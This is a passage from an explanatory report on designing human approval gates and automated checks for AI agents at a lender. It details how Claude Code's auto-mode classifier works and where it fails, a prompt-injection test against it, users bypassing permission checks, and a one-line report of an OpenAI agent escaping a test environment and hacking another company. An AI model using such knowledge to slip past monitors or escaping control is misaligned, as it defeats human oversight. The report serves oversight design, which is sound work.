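The line about past mistakes could make reviewers complacent, since 97 in 100 sounds like a reason to approve. It is still better than "high", which is vague. It appears after the facts of the case so that the analyst considers those first. The longer request also takes longer to read. If it adds 17 seconds, as the linked version did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the lender pays about 14p more per freeze.

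### Making the reviewer give a reason

Many systems require a reason only when the reviewer rejects a request. Rejecting then takes a minute of typing instead of the one click needed to approve, so a busy reviewer has an incentive to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a written reason for either answer and record their own judgement before they see the system's.

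Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice, than when it only gave them explanations. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a firm that chooses its design from reviewer surveys may remove the most effective feature.

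The lender can ask for a separate first judgement on loan refusals, which its reviewers already spend ten minutes on. The reviewer reads the documents, marks the application "lend", "refuse" or "unsure", and only then sees the agent's proposal. To give her reason, she selects the fact that decided the case and adds a sentence. If the form had only a blank text box, reviewers would soon write "agree with score" or paste in fluent paragraphs from a chatbot. Freezes are too urgent for a separate first judgement, but the analyst can still select the deciding fact.

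Encouraging people to question the software can make discrimination worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines lending systems that prompt a person to look harder when the model is unsure. That person may then refuse applicants the model would have accepted, and may do so more often for a protected group. The lender's reviewers see only proposed refusals, so they can't turn down anyone the agent would accept, but they could overturn refusals more readily for some applicants than for others. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality. The lender should therefore compare which groups benefit when reviewers overturn a refusal.

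### One reviewer or two

Two reviewers who each catch half of the mistakes should together catch three-quarters, provided that what one misses doesn't depend on what the other misses. If each catches 13.6%, together they would catch only 25%, which is still too few to justify the gate on freezes.

Flight crews are a good test of that independence, because two pilots are supposed to check each other. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated cockpit. The crews were just as likely as the people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the automation and to miss a problem it had not reported.

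A second reviewer also stops more correct actions if either reviewer can reject them. Suppose half of the £6 cost of reviewing a freeze is staff time, and a second analyst works at the same time as the first. Her time costs £3 and, if her mistakes are independent of the first analyst's, she prevents another £4.50 of harm. But if each analyst wrongly rejects 2% of correct freezes, the second one also adds £7.60 in fraud losses. The lender is better off spending the money on a phone call to the customer.

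Two reviewers make more sense when a delay does little harm, such as when the lender closes an account permanently. Each should decide without seeing the other's decision. It also helps to give them different work, for example by having one check the transactions while the other speaks to the customer.

### Choosing and training reviewers

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names. Reviewers probably have others. Warning reviewers about automation bias helps only partly. In the flight experiment, training about it reduced how many wrong instructions people followed, but not how many unreported problems they missed.

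A reviewer has to be able to make the decision without the agent. The lender should choose fraud analysts who have handled cases by phone and lending staff who have assessed applications themselves. Both should regularly decide some cases without the agent's help to maintain their skills.

Reviewers also need permission to do more than accept or reject. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for firms, including whether reviewers can correct information that the software has misread and when they should not use the system at all. If the agent has misread the nurse's income, the reviewer should be able to correct the figure and have the application scored again.

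The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI system and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The lender should therefore state in writing that reviewers must overturn a refusal based on a wrong figure, even if this slows the queue or leads to a less profitable loan.

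The lender can easily give reviewers feedback on freezes, because it usually learns within days whether the fraud was real. Loan refusals are harder, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. For these, the lender can have an experienced colleague decide a few of the same applications each week without seeing the reviewer's decisions, then discuss any differences with the reviewer.

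### How many requests a person should answer

Doctors pay less attention as alerts accumulate. In a study of alert fatigue at American clinics, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each further reminder during the same patient visit. But fewer requests do not guarantee more careful answers. In the experiment by Yan, some participants first set rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and mostly chose "ask me". They then answered about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action individually. The experiment doesn't show why, but they may have felt that the rules already protected them.

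None of this research gives a safe daily maximum for loan files, so the lender has to choose one and monitor the results. Its hundred daily refusals take 16 hours and 40 minutes to review at ten minutes each. Two people could finish them in full-time shifts with some overtime. For the same reviewing cost, four people could each do 25 in a little over four hours and spend the rest of the day on appeals and calls to applicants.

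The lender should give reviewers the cases in random order and compare the first hour of a shift with the last. With only one wrong refusal a day, the lender would need months to notice a drop in overturned refusals. It can see much sooner whether reviewers are spending less time on each file or have stopped opening the payslips. It can also measure the catch rate directly by planting test cases. The system should have no button that approves several refusals at once, like the one Cigna's system reportedly had.

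### When nobody answers

A request that arrives at 2 a.m. may wait until morning, so the lender has to decide in advance what happens in the meantime. The usual advice, which IMDA also gives, is to refuse the action by default. Anthropic's system does something similar, ending the task if its automated check repeatedly blocks the agent and there is no user to ask. That works well for programming, because an unfinished task seldom hurts anyone.

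When a request to freeze an account goes unanswered, doing nothing can be the most harmful choice. By the lender's figures, letting every payment through until morning would cost an average of £388 per request in fraud, while freezing the account without approval would cost £18 in mistakes. Blocking only payments to new payees would reduce the cost of mistakes to £3 and still stop much of the fraud. The lender should make that block the default and have the system call a duty analyst if nobody has answered within fifteen minutes.

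No person has decided on such a block, so the lender may need to provide the legal safeguards in Britain and rely on an exception to Article 22 in the EU. The block should end at a fixed time unless an analyst renews it. When the analyst arrives in the morning, the system should rebuild the request from current records, because the customer may have called overnight and confirmed the payment.

If no reviewer has responded to an agent's proposed loan refusal, the application stays open and the applicant receives no refusal letter. After two working days without a review, the case goes to a manager, and the lender tells the applicant that its decision will be late.

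## Cutting the number of approvals without losing protection

A reviewer at the lender has about six hours a day for reviews after breaks and meetings. Spending two minutes on each of the agent's 4,000 daily actions would take 133 hours, or about 22 people. Reviewing only the day's 150 refusals, freezes and shift changes would take 25 hours, or just over four people, even at ten minutes each, which is more than most freezes and shift changes need.

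So the lender employs five reviewers, who together have 30 hours a day for reviews. Suppose the agent proposes 200 refusals one Monday instead of the usual 100. Reviewing everything at the normal pace would take nearly 42 hours. If the reviewers cleared the queue by evening, each case would get about seven minutes, and a manager who looked only at the number of completed reviews would notice nothing wrong. The lender should review the freezes first and let the remaining applications wait until Tuesday.

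The other 3,850 actions go ahead without a prompt, so they need protection that doesn't depend on somebody answering one.

### Narrow permissions

The least burdensome protection is to make the harmful action impossible. The Financial Stability Board recommends in its draft that firms give an agent, and any agents it passes work to, only the permissions their tasks require. For example, the lender's refund tool can accept only the card that paid the fee, a limit that applies at any hour without a reviewer.

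Permissions fail when they cover more than their names suggest. At the lender, a tool for updating phone numbers might accept a blank entry, which would stop a customer's fraud alerts. In its guide to configuring Claude Code, Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule allowing one command can let through a destructive option that the rule's writer didn't foresee. Rules that require approval can fail too. A rule that checks for commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, misses the same command if Claude words it differently.

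Suppliers' labels are an unreliable guide to what a tool can do. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compared labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" on 481 tools with their own ratings of how reversible each tool's effects are. The labels and ratings disagreed for 118 tools. The ratings are only drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's suggestions, he agreed with 75. The lender should therefore test each tool itself, including with inputs that nobody is supposed to enter.

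An agent may also get past its limits. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Caps per action and per day

The lender lets its agent refund up to £100 at a time. Suppose an employee enters a fee rule wrongly, and the agent refunds a £30 late fee to 700 customers who should have paid it. Every refund is under the limit, but together they cost £21,000.

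A separate daily cap for each kind of refund would limit the loss better than one cap on all refunds. Ordinary refunds already come to £21,000 a day, so a single cap would have to be higher, say £25,000. If wrong refunds made up half of that total, the lender would lose £12,500 before the agent reached the cap, and customers with genuine claims would then have to wait. Late-fee refunds normally total £2,100 a day, so a £3,000 cap on them would keep the loss below £3,000. Once the agent reaches that cap, further late-fee refunds should wait for a person to review them, since some of those customers will be owed the money.

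Caps don't catch mistakes that reduce spending. If the agent underpays 70 late-fee refunds by £10 each, the day's total falls from £2,100 to £1,400. The lender needs an alert for unusually low daily totals as well as a cap on the total.

### Delays and undo periods

A delay lets someone stop an action before it affects anyone. If the lender holds each refund for an hour, about 70 are waiting at any time during a ten-hour day. The faulty late-fee rule would double that number, which could set off an alarm in time for a manager to cancel the wrong refunds. Without the alarm, the delay would only make customers wait an hour longer.

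Sometimes the affected person can do the checking. The lender can message a customer as soon as the agent changes her payment plan and let her cancel the change until the next payment. This works because she asked for the change and knows what she wanted. Delaying a refusal letter by a day wouldn't help the nurse, because she can't object to a decision she hasn't heard about.

Undoing an action after it takes effect is harder. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

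- The system has a full record of how things were before.
- Whoever acted can restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund paid by mistake fails the second condition because the lender can't simply take the money back from the customer's bank. A freeze fails the third condition once her rent payment bounces.

Restoring an old record can also destroy newer information. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a whole file, they erased the changes someone else had made since. If the lender restored Monday's copy of a customer's record on Wednesday, it could delete the new address she gave on Tuesday. The lender should reverse only the entry the agent changed, and only if nobody has changed that entry again.

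Developers seldom provide even this much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a way to undo an agent's actions in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo payments or deletions were rarer still. A firm that buys an agent with an "undo" feature should ask the supplier to demonstrate it by reversing a real payment.

Sorting actions by reversibility may not reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent sessions. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. Only one of those requests was avoided by saving a copy of a file before the agent added to it.

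### Samples and wider autonomy

The lender can check 20 random refunds a day, which will soon reveal a common mistake but may take months to reveal a rare one. If one refund in a thousand went to the wrong customer, the lender would have to check about 3,000 refunds, or about 150 working days' worth, to have a 95% chance of including a misdirected one. The lender can find some rare mistakes sooner by also checking the largest refunds and the first few after any change to the agent or the fee rules.

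Good results can also justify giving the agent more freedom. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests limiting what agents can reach until a firm is confident that they can act safely. It does not specify how many successes would be enough, but the lender can work out a number.

Suppose the lender wants the agent to take over refunds of about £150 from staff. At first a person must approve each refund, which costs £1 and catches half of the mistakes. Approval costs more than it saves once fewer than about 1.3% of these refunds are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the lender needs about 450 refunds in which the reviewer finds no mistake. At 15 refunds per working day, that takes six weeks. If the lender forgot that the reviewer misses half of the mistakes, it would stop after 225 refunds and remove the approval step too early.

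The count should start again whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model, because the old results came from a different agent. The lender should also not leave this decision to individual employees who are tired of prompts. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

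### How Claude Code's automated check works

An automated check can examine every action, including those a sample would miss. Some checks are fixed rules. For example, the lender's software can block any refund larger than the fee the customer paid. Where no simple rule would catch the mistake, a second AI model can review the action.

Claude Code's *auto mode* works this way, and Anthropic has documented it in unusual detail. Each action goes through the following steps.

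1. Rules written by the user or the firm come first. They can allow an action, block it or require a person's answer.
2. Most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder go ahead.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's requests to its tools. It doesn't normally receive what the tools return, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly. But this also limits what it can verify. If the agent tries to delete job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

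Under the default rules, the classifier always blocks Claude from sending the user's code or passwords to an unapproved outside address, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A specific request overrides most other blocks. Anthropic explains that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the code's shared history, but an explicit instruction to do that does. An employee's own exceptions can also override these blocks, even ones her employer wrote. A firm that wants a limit nobody can waive has to put it among the rules that run first.

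The user can also set limits in conversation. If she tells Claude to wait for her review before releasing new software, the classifier enforces that. But the system can lose the instruction when it shortens a long conversation.

Auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves an action. When no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of the task. An earlier version ended the task instead. If the classifier gives no usable answer, the system denies the action.

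Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission, such as a vague request or the user's earlier approval of something similar. A lender's check could make the same mistake if it treated "sort out my missed payment" as permission to lengthen the loan.

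In a later test, an outside company attacked three Claude models 720 times by planting malicious instructions in what they read, and no attack succeeded in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check off, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection.

### Comparing real sessions

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database,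 appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the check. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because it reacted to blocked commands, the extra harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Then about six of every 1,000 manual sessions would be flagged and involve serious harm, compared with seven of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often its system flagged each kind of session.

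Users could also choose their mode, and some chose manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) interviews Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he changes live systems and checks each step himself. If many people do this, the manual sessions contain more work in which a mistake would be serious. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the check caused the difference, but it does show that serious harm still happens when a person can refuse each action.

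The productivity figures have a similar weakness. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but they may have been more productive before they switched. Vorwerck also says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests in the morning. Someone still has to review the finished changes, which takes up part of the time that auto mode saves.

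### From programming to decisions about people

Claude Code's classifier relies heavily on what the user asked for. It couldn't judge a loan refusal that way, because the refusal isn't something the nurse requested. A different check could compare the refusal with the lender's policy, but it would also need her payslips. Without them, a refusal based on a misread income could still appear to follow the policy.

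Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code, but if the nurse loses a flat because the loan didn't arrive, correcting the decision a week later won't get it back.

Even enthusiastic users of auto mode are more careful when an action affects other people. Zhou reviews each comment that Claude writes on a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic doesn't make auto mode the default for organisations that use its settings for American health privacy law.

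The legal test is also whether a person was meaningfully involved, so the lender's 40 daily EU refusals still need a reviewer even if a second model finds more of the mistakes. The model can help the reviewer by flagging any refusal in which the agent's income figure differs from the payslip. If it finds 80% of wrong refusals and the reviewer catches half of the rest, together they catch 90%. But a reviewer who trusts the model may stop reading the files it hasn't flagged. The lender would then be paying for reviews that add nothing and might no longer count as meaningful human involvement.

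An automated check could more plausibly replace the reviewer for account freezes. With an attentive analyst, mistakes, review and delay cost £15 per freeze on average. A check that also caught half of the mistakes but cost only a few pence would cut that to about £9. The lender would still have to meet the legal conditions for automated decisions. It should first run the check on past freezes, where it knows which customers were innocent, and count how many real frauds the check would have let through.

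### The conflict with automation goals

The lender's 25 hours of review cost £750 a day, which an executive with a savings target will want to reduce.

Without an approval gate, customers get their refunds sooner and reviewers have more time for difficult requests. Some work also moves too fast for individual approval. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and staff approve each rule before it takes effect. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The agent contributed to the fall, but the figure doesn't show how much. If a rule blocks an innocent customer's payment, the rule's approval doesn't mean that anyone has considered that customer's case.

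Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that reducing supervision shifts checking elsewhere, often to users who find problems too late to prevent them. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how the agent used its tools, and 37 how the system recorded its actions. Only six made clear where someone could step in, two how to repair a mistake, and one how a person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo didn't choose the documents to be representative, and firms may have controls they don't make public. But a firm that relied on similar documents to choose an agent would learn much more about what the agent could do than about how to correct it.

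A detailed log also doesn't help a customer who can't see it. If the lender removes an approval step, it should use part of what it saves to help her, by putting a reference number and a way to reach a person in every message about the agent's actions.

Staff can lose skills when they approve fewer actions. DIGIT reports that the Financial Stability Board's final text lists "workforce deskilling" among the risks of AI. Analysts who see only unusual cases get less practice in recognising ordinary ones, and the firm employs fewer analysts. If the lender had to switch off its agent tomorrow, its five reviewers would have 30 hours for work that takes 133 hours just to check, so they could handle less than a quarter of it. The lender should decide now which actions the reviewers would handle first, probably freezes and payment-plan changes for customers in debt, and rehearse a day without the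 agent.

Accountability also becomes harder to assign. Kunsman says that "you're still responsible for what happens", and it is clear who "you" is when one engineer runs his own agent. At the lender, one employee writes the fee rules, another sets the cap and a third looks after the agent, so each can blame the others for a wrong refund. A named manager should therefore decide whether to remove a gate and answer for what the agent does without it. She also needs the authority to restore the gate the same day.

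## Recording a sign-off and testing whether it is real

Months after the lender refuses a loan, a regulator or court may ask who made the decision and how. By then the reviewer may have left or forgotten the case. Uber lost the Dutch case over its drivers partly because it could not show what its two employees had contributed. So the lender needs to record each review as it happens. It also needs to test its reviewers, because a careless review can leave much the same record as a good one.

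### What the record has to show

A click on "approve" proves little on its own. In *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation*, Devin (2026) argues that a firm may be able to prove that it approved an AI system, monitored it and had a person present, yet be unable to explain why it relied on a particular output. Devin finds that the documentation recommended in the Financial Stability Board's draft mainly describes each use of AI, not each decision. Devin works professionally on this kind of evidence and so stands to benefit if firms want more of it, but the Uber ruling supports the point.

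An outsider should be able to tell from the record what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw, who decided and when, on what authority and why, and what the firm then did. Devin's standard is whether the firm was justified in relying on the output at the time, even if the decision later proves wrong. The lender must therefore save the documents as they were on the day of the decision. If the record only linked to the nurse's current customer file, a pay rise in August would make a sound refusal in June look like a mistake.

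The sample record below shows the refusal of the nurse's loan. The agent misread her income and the reviewer corrected the figure, but the loan was still unaffordable.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | Refuse £6,000 over 36 months and send the attached letter. Version 2, 10:10 on 16 June 2026. |
| On what grounds? | She would have £22 left each month after bills, debts and the new repayment of £208. The lender's minimum is £200. |
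| Was there an earlier version? | Version 1, 09:40. It used an income of £1,900 and showed a monthly shortfall of £978. |
| What had the customer agreed to? | Use of twelve months of bank transactions, 15 June. Copy of the wording attached. |
| What did the reviewer see? | April and May payslips, bank transactions and credit report. She opened all of them. Copies attached. |
| What did she think first? | "Unsure", 10:08, before the agent's proposal appeared. |
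| Who decided? | Helen Marsh, lending reviewer. |
| With what authority? | May grant or refuse loans up to £10,000. The head of credit gave her this authority on 12 January 2026. |
| When? | Opened the file at 10:01, decided at 10:14. |
| What does her signature mean? | She is responsible for the decision to refuse. |
| Why did she refuse? | Deciding fact: £22 left each month. "I corrected her income to £2,900 from the May payslip. Her rent and card debts still leave too little." |
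| What did the system do? | Sent the letter at 10:15, after checking that it matched version 2. |
| Which software and rules applied? | Agent release 5.3. Scoring rules that the head of credit signed off in March. |
| What happened later? | She asked for a review on 22 June. A different reviewer upheld the refusal on 25 June. |

The entry for version 1 is the best evidence that the review was real. If the system had overwritten it, the record would show only that the reviewer agreed with the agent. The lender also learns from this entry that the agent can misread a payslip.

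The agent's own account of its reasoning can't replace these entries. Devin warns firms not to treat such an account as proof of how a decision came about unless other evidence supports it.

The lender doesn't need this much detail for every action. For large numbers of minor decisions, Devin would accept evidence about the controls, such as the approved rules, the limits and a sample of cases that the firm can reconstruct. The lender can keep a full record for each of the 150 actions it holds each day. For the 700 refunds, it can keep the fee rules, the caps and the results of its daily check of 20.

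### What laws and standards require

No text in the table requires everything in the specimen.

| Text | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | The reviewer's reasons and, in most uses, her name |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | US law, for records that drug and food regulations require | The signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature | The signer's reasons and what she saw |
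| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | The contents of an approval record |
| EN 18286 | Voluntary, but helps suppliers comply with the AI Act | Quality management | The contents of an approval record |
| prEN 18229, Parts 1 and 3 | Drafts | Logging and human oversight | Not yet settled |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Documented processes for human oversight | The contents of an approval record |

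The GDPR already requires firms to be able to show that they comply with it, so the lender can't wait until 2027 to start keeping records.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and these include the identity of the people who verified a match. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* confirms that the Act prescribes no general format or fields. A lender could therefore log everything its agent did without recording whether a reviewer opened the file.

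Suppliers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for firms that use the systems, and requires many financial firms to keep the logs with the documentation already mandatory under financial law. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendment left that duty in place.

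Six months is too short a time to keep the records of a disputed decision. The Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2026 for a practice that had ended in 2022. The lender should keep its sign-off records for six years, the usual time limit for a contract claim in England. To limit how much personal data it holds, it can delete most of the bank transactions sooner and keep the pages used to make the decision.

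Logs are useless if nobody can find them. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, notes that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. The lender can test this by asking an employee outside the lending team to produce, within a day, the full record of a refusal from five months ago.

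The Act also requires firms to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use AI for credit scoring. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, and the firm must notify the regulator of the results. An inspector can then compare that description with the sign-off records.

**Management standards.** ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation governs its use of AI. According to Aviso Consultancy, one of the standard's controls requires an organisation to decide when to log events, and to log them at least while the system is in use. The standard now has a European edition, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists as published in Slovenia in May. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not prove compliance with the AI Act, for which the EU has commissioned separate standards.

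The first of those is EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that supply AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it took effect under the AI Act on 14 October. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written when the standard was a draft, explained that suppliers that follow it should benefit from a presumption that they meet the Act's quality management duty. Following the standard does not show whether a particular lender's reviewers catch mistakes.

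The European standards that come closest to covering an approval gate are still drafts. The May draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), says it should not be called a European Standard yet. Its only clause with a heading about the people involved in review is under remote biometric identification, which matches the limit in Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that a related international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft in June. The German consultation on the human oversight draft, available in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), closed on 7 October. That draft has clauses on overload and on testing for automation bias. A lender could already ask its supplier whether it has tested for automation bias.

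Onyx Security's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the four functions of the voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as govern, map, measure and manage. Under the framework, firms should define and document their processes for human oversight, but they can choose the form of the record.

**American signature rules.** eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), known as Part 11, applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as those of drug manufacturers. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The system must check that the signer has the authority to sign, and keep a time-stamped history in which later changes don't obscure earlier entries.

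Part 11 does not apply to the lender, but the lender should copy its rule that a signed record must state what the signature means. Helen Marsh signed as the person responsible for the refusal. A colleague who only checked the arithmetic would sign for "review", and the lender could not later present that colleague as the decision-maker.

Part 11 also requires people who sign with a password to re-enter at least part of their login for each further signature in a session. That would make it hard to sign fifty medical denials in ten seconds, the way the former Cigna doctor described, unless the whole batch counted as one record. But the rule doesn't require the signer to give a reason or to have opened the file.

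### Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose a reviewer approves a £150 refund, and the agent then sends £1,500 or pays the £150 twice. The record would show a genuine approval, but it wouldn't match what the agent paid. Part 11 requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. For an agent, the approval also has to be linked to the tool that carries out the action, so that the tool pays only the approved amount, and only once.

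The lender can create that link with a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from the exact contents of a request. Changing a single digit in the request produces a different code.

1. The agent proposes an action. The system saves the full request, including the amount, the recipient, the text of any letter and the documents behind it, and calculates the hash.
2. The system builds the reviewer's screen from the saved request, so she sees what the tool will receive.
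3. She approves. The system stores the hash with her name, the time, the meaning of her signature and an expiry time.
4. Just before the tool runs, the system calculates the hash again from what the agent is sending. If the codes differ, the approval has expired or the agent has already used it, the action waits for a new approval.

The lender has to include the letter in the hash, because otherwise the agent could give the nurse a reason that nobody had approved. Including the time of sending, however, would make every approval fail.

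Facts can also change while the request stays the same. If a new payslip arrives after the reviewer's decision but before the letter goes out, the system should hold the letter and show her the payslip.

Help Net Security also notes that a regulator may ask the lender months later to prove that nobody has altered the log. The lender can include the hash of each entry in the next one, so that changing an entry breaks every link after it. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the links, so the lender should also send the latest hash to its auditor each day. These checks can detect changes to an entry but not an entry that was false when written, so the agent should have no permission to write approval entries.

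### Limiting surveillance of reviewers

A sign-off record also shows how an employee works. Logs that name the people operating a system are personal data, as datenschutz notizen points out, so a firm has to balance the AI Act's minimum retention period against data protection law.

To show that a review took place, the lender needs a record of which documents the reviewer opened, how long she spent on the case, what she decided and why. It doesn't need to record her keystrokes or film her at her desk. It can keep the total time in the case record and delete the minute-by-minute details after a year. Managers can use team-wide figures, and look at one person's records only after a complaint or another event the lender has defined in advance. The lender should explain the monitoring to reviewers before it begins.

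Close monitoring can also make the evidence less reliable. If managers reward long reading times, a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. If the lender used AI to evaluate reviewers' performance, that software would also be high-risk under the AI Act.

### Planting mistakes to measure the catch rate

The ICO cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said that people check its output, and 67% reported significant checking. Neither figure measures how many mistakes those checks catch.

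*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to find out whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told reviewers about automation bias. Or the auditor can observe whether reviewers detect and correct wrong outputs. The checklist is easy to use, but a firm can pass it with reviewers who catch no errors. Observing reviewers gives direct evidence, but it takes expertise, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by observing reviewers when the checklist gives no clear answer.

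The AI Act is easy to turn into a checklist because it refers to enabling people to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also notes that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between suppliers and the firms that use their systems. A reviewer who is fully aware of the bias can still miss a wrong income figure, so the lender should run the test for loan refusals.

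The lender plants 60 wrong refusals among the real ones, one each working day for twelve weeks. An experienced lending manager makes them from old applications, changing the names and other identifying details and putting one mistake in each. In 20 files the agent has misread the applicant's income, in 20 it has counted someone else's debt, and in 20 it has broken the lender's own rules. The system blocks the letters for the planted refusals. Reviewers know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are planted.

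Planting one file a day keeps the test realistic. The agent already makes about one wrong refusal a day, so the planted file raises the share of refusals that are wrong from 1% to 2%. Planting all 60 on one day would raise it to 38% and make the test too easy.

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of the 60, or 75%. Another 60 files would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, shows which underlying catch rates fit the result:

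**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here *p* is the measured catch rate (0.75), *n* is the number of planted files (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 73.5% plus or minus 10.7 percentage points, or roughly 63% to 84%. The range narrows slowly as the number of planted files increases.

| Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
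| 60 | 45 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| 240 | 180 | 75% | 69% to 80% |

The lender has assumed throughout that reviewers catch half of the wrong refusals, and the whole interval for 60 files is above that. It can test the gate on account freezes the same way. That gate must catch at least a third of mistaken freezes to pay for itself. If analysts caught only 8 of 60, the interval would run from 7% to 24%, and the lender could conclude that the gate was losing money.

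The lender should report the results by type of mistake, because the average can hide a serious weakness. The 45 catches might consist of 19 misread incomes, 18 broken rules and only 8 of the 20 files with someone else's debt.

An organization should not rank its reviewers by their results on planted files. With five reviewers, each sees about twelve of these files. Even if all five had the same true catch rate of 75%, there would be a 58% chance that at least one caught seven or fewer, so a manager who disciplined that person would usually be punishing bad luck.

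The lender also needs to plant refusals that experienced staff have confirmed are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score. Sixty of these would bring the total to 120 files, which would cost £600 to review at £5 each.

Planted files contain only the kinds of mistake that the lender has thought of. Other kinds can show up in the refusals that an experienced colleague decides independently each week. Discrimination is harder to test for because, as Langer and colleagues point out, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. One partial test is to give different reviewers the same application under different names and compare their decisions.

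Singapore's IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. The lender could repeat the test every year and whenever its supplier changes the model or several reviewers leave.

### Why approval rates prove little

Managers often look first at how many requests a reviewer approves, because the system already counts approvals. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are wrong.

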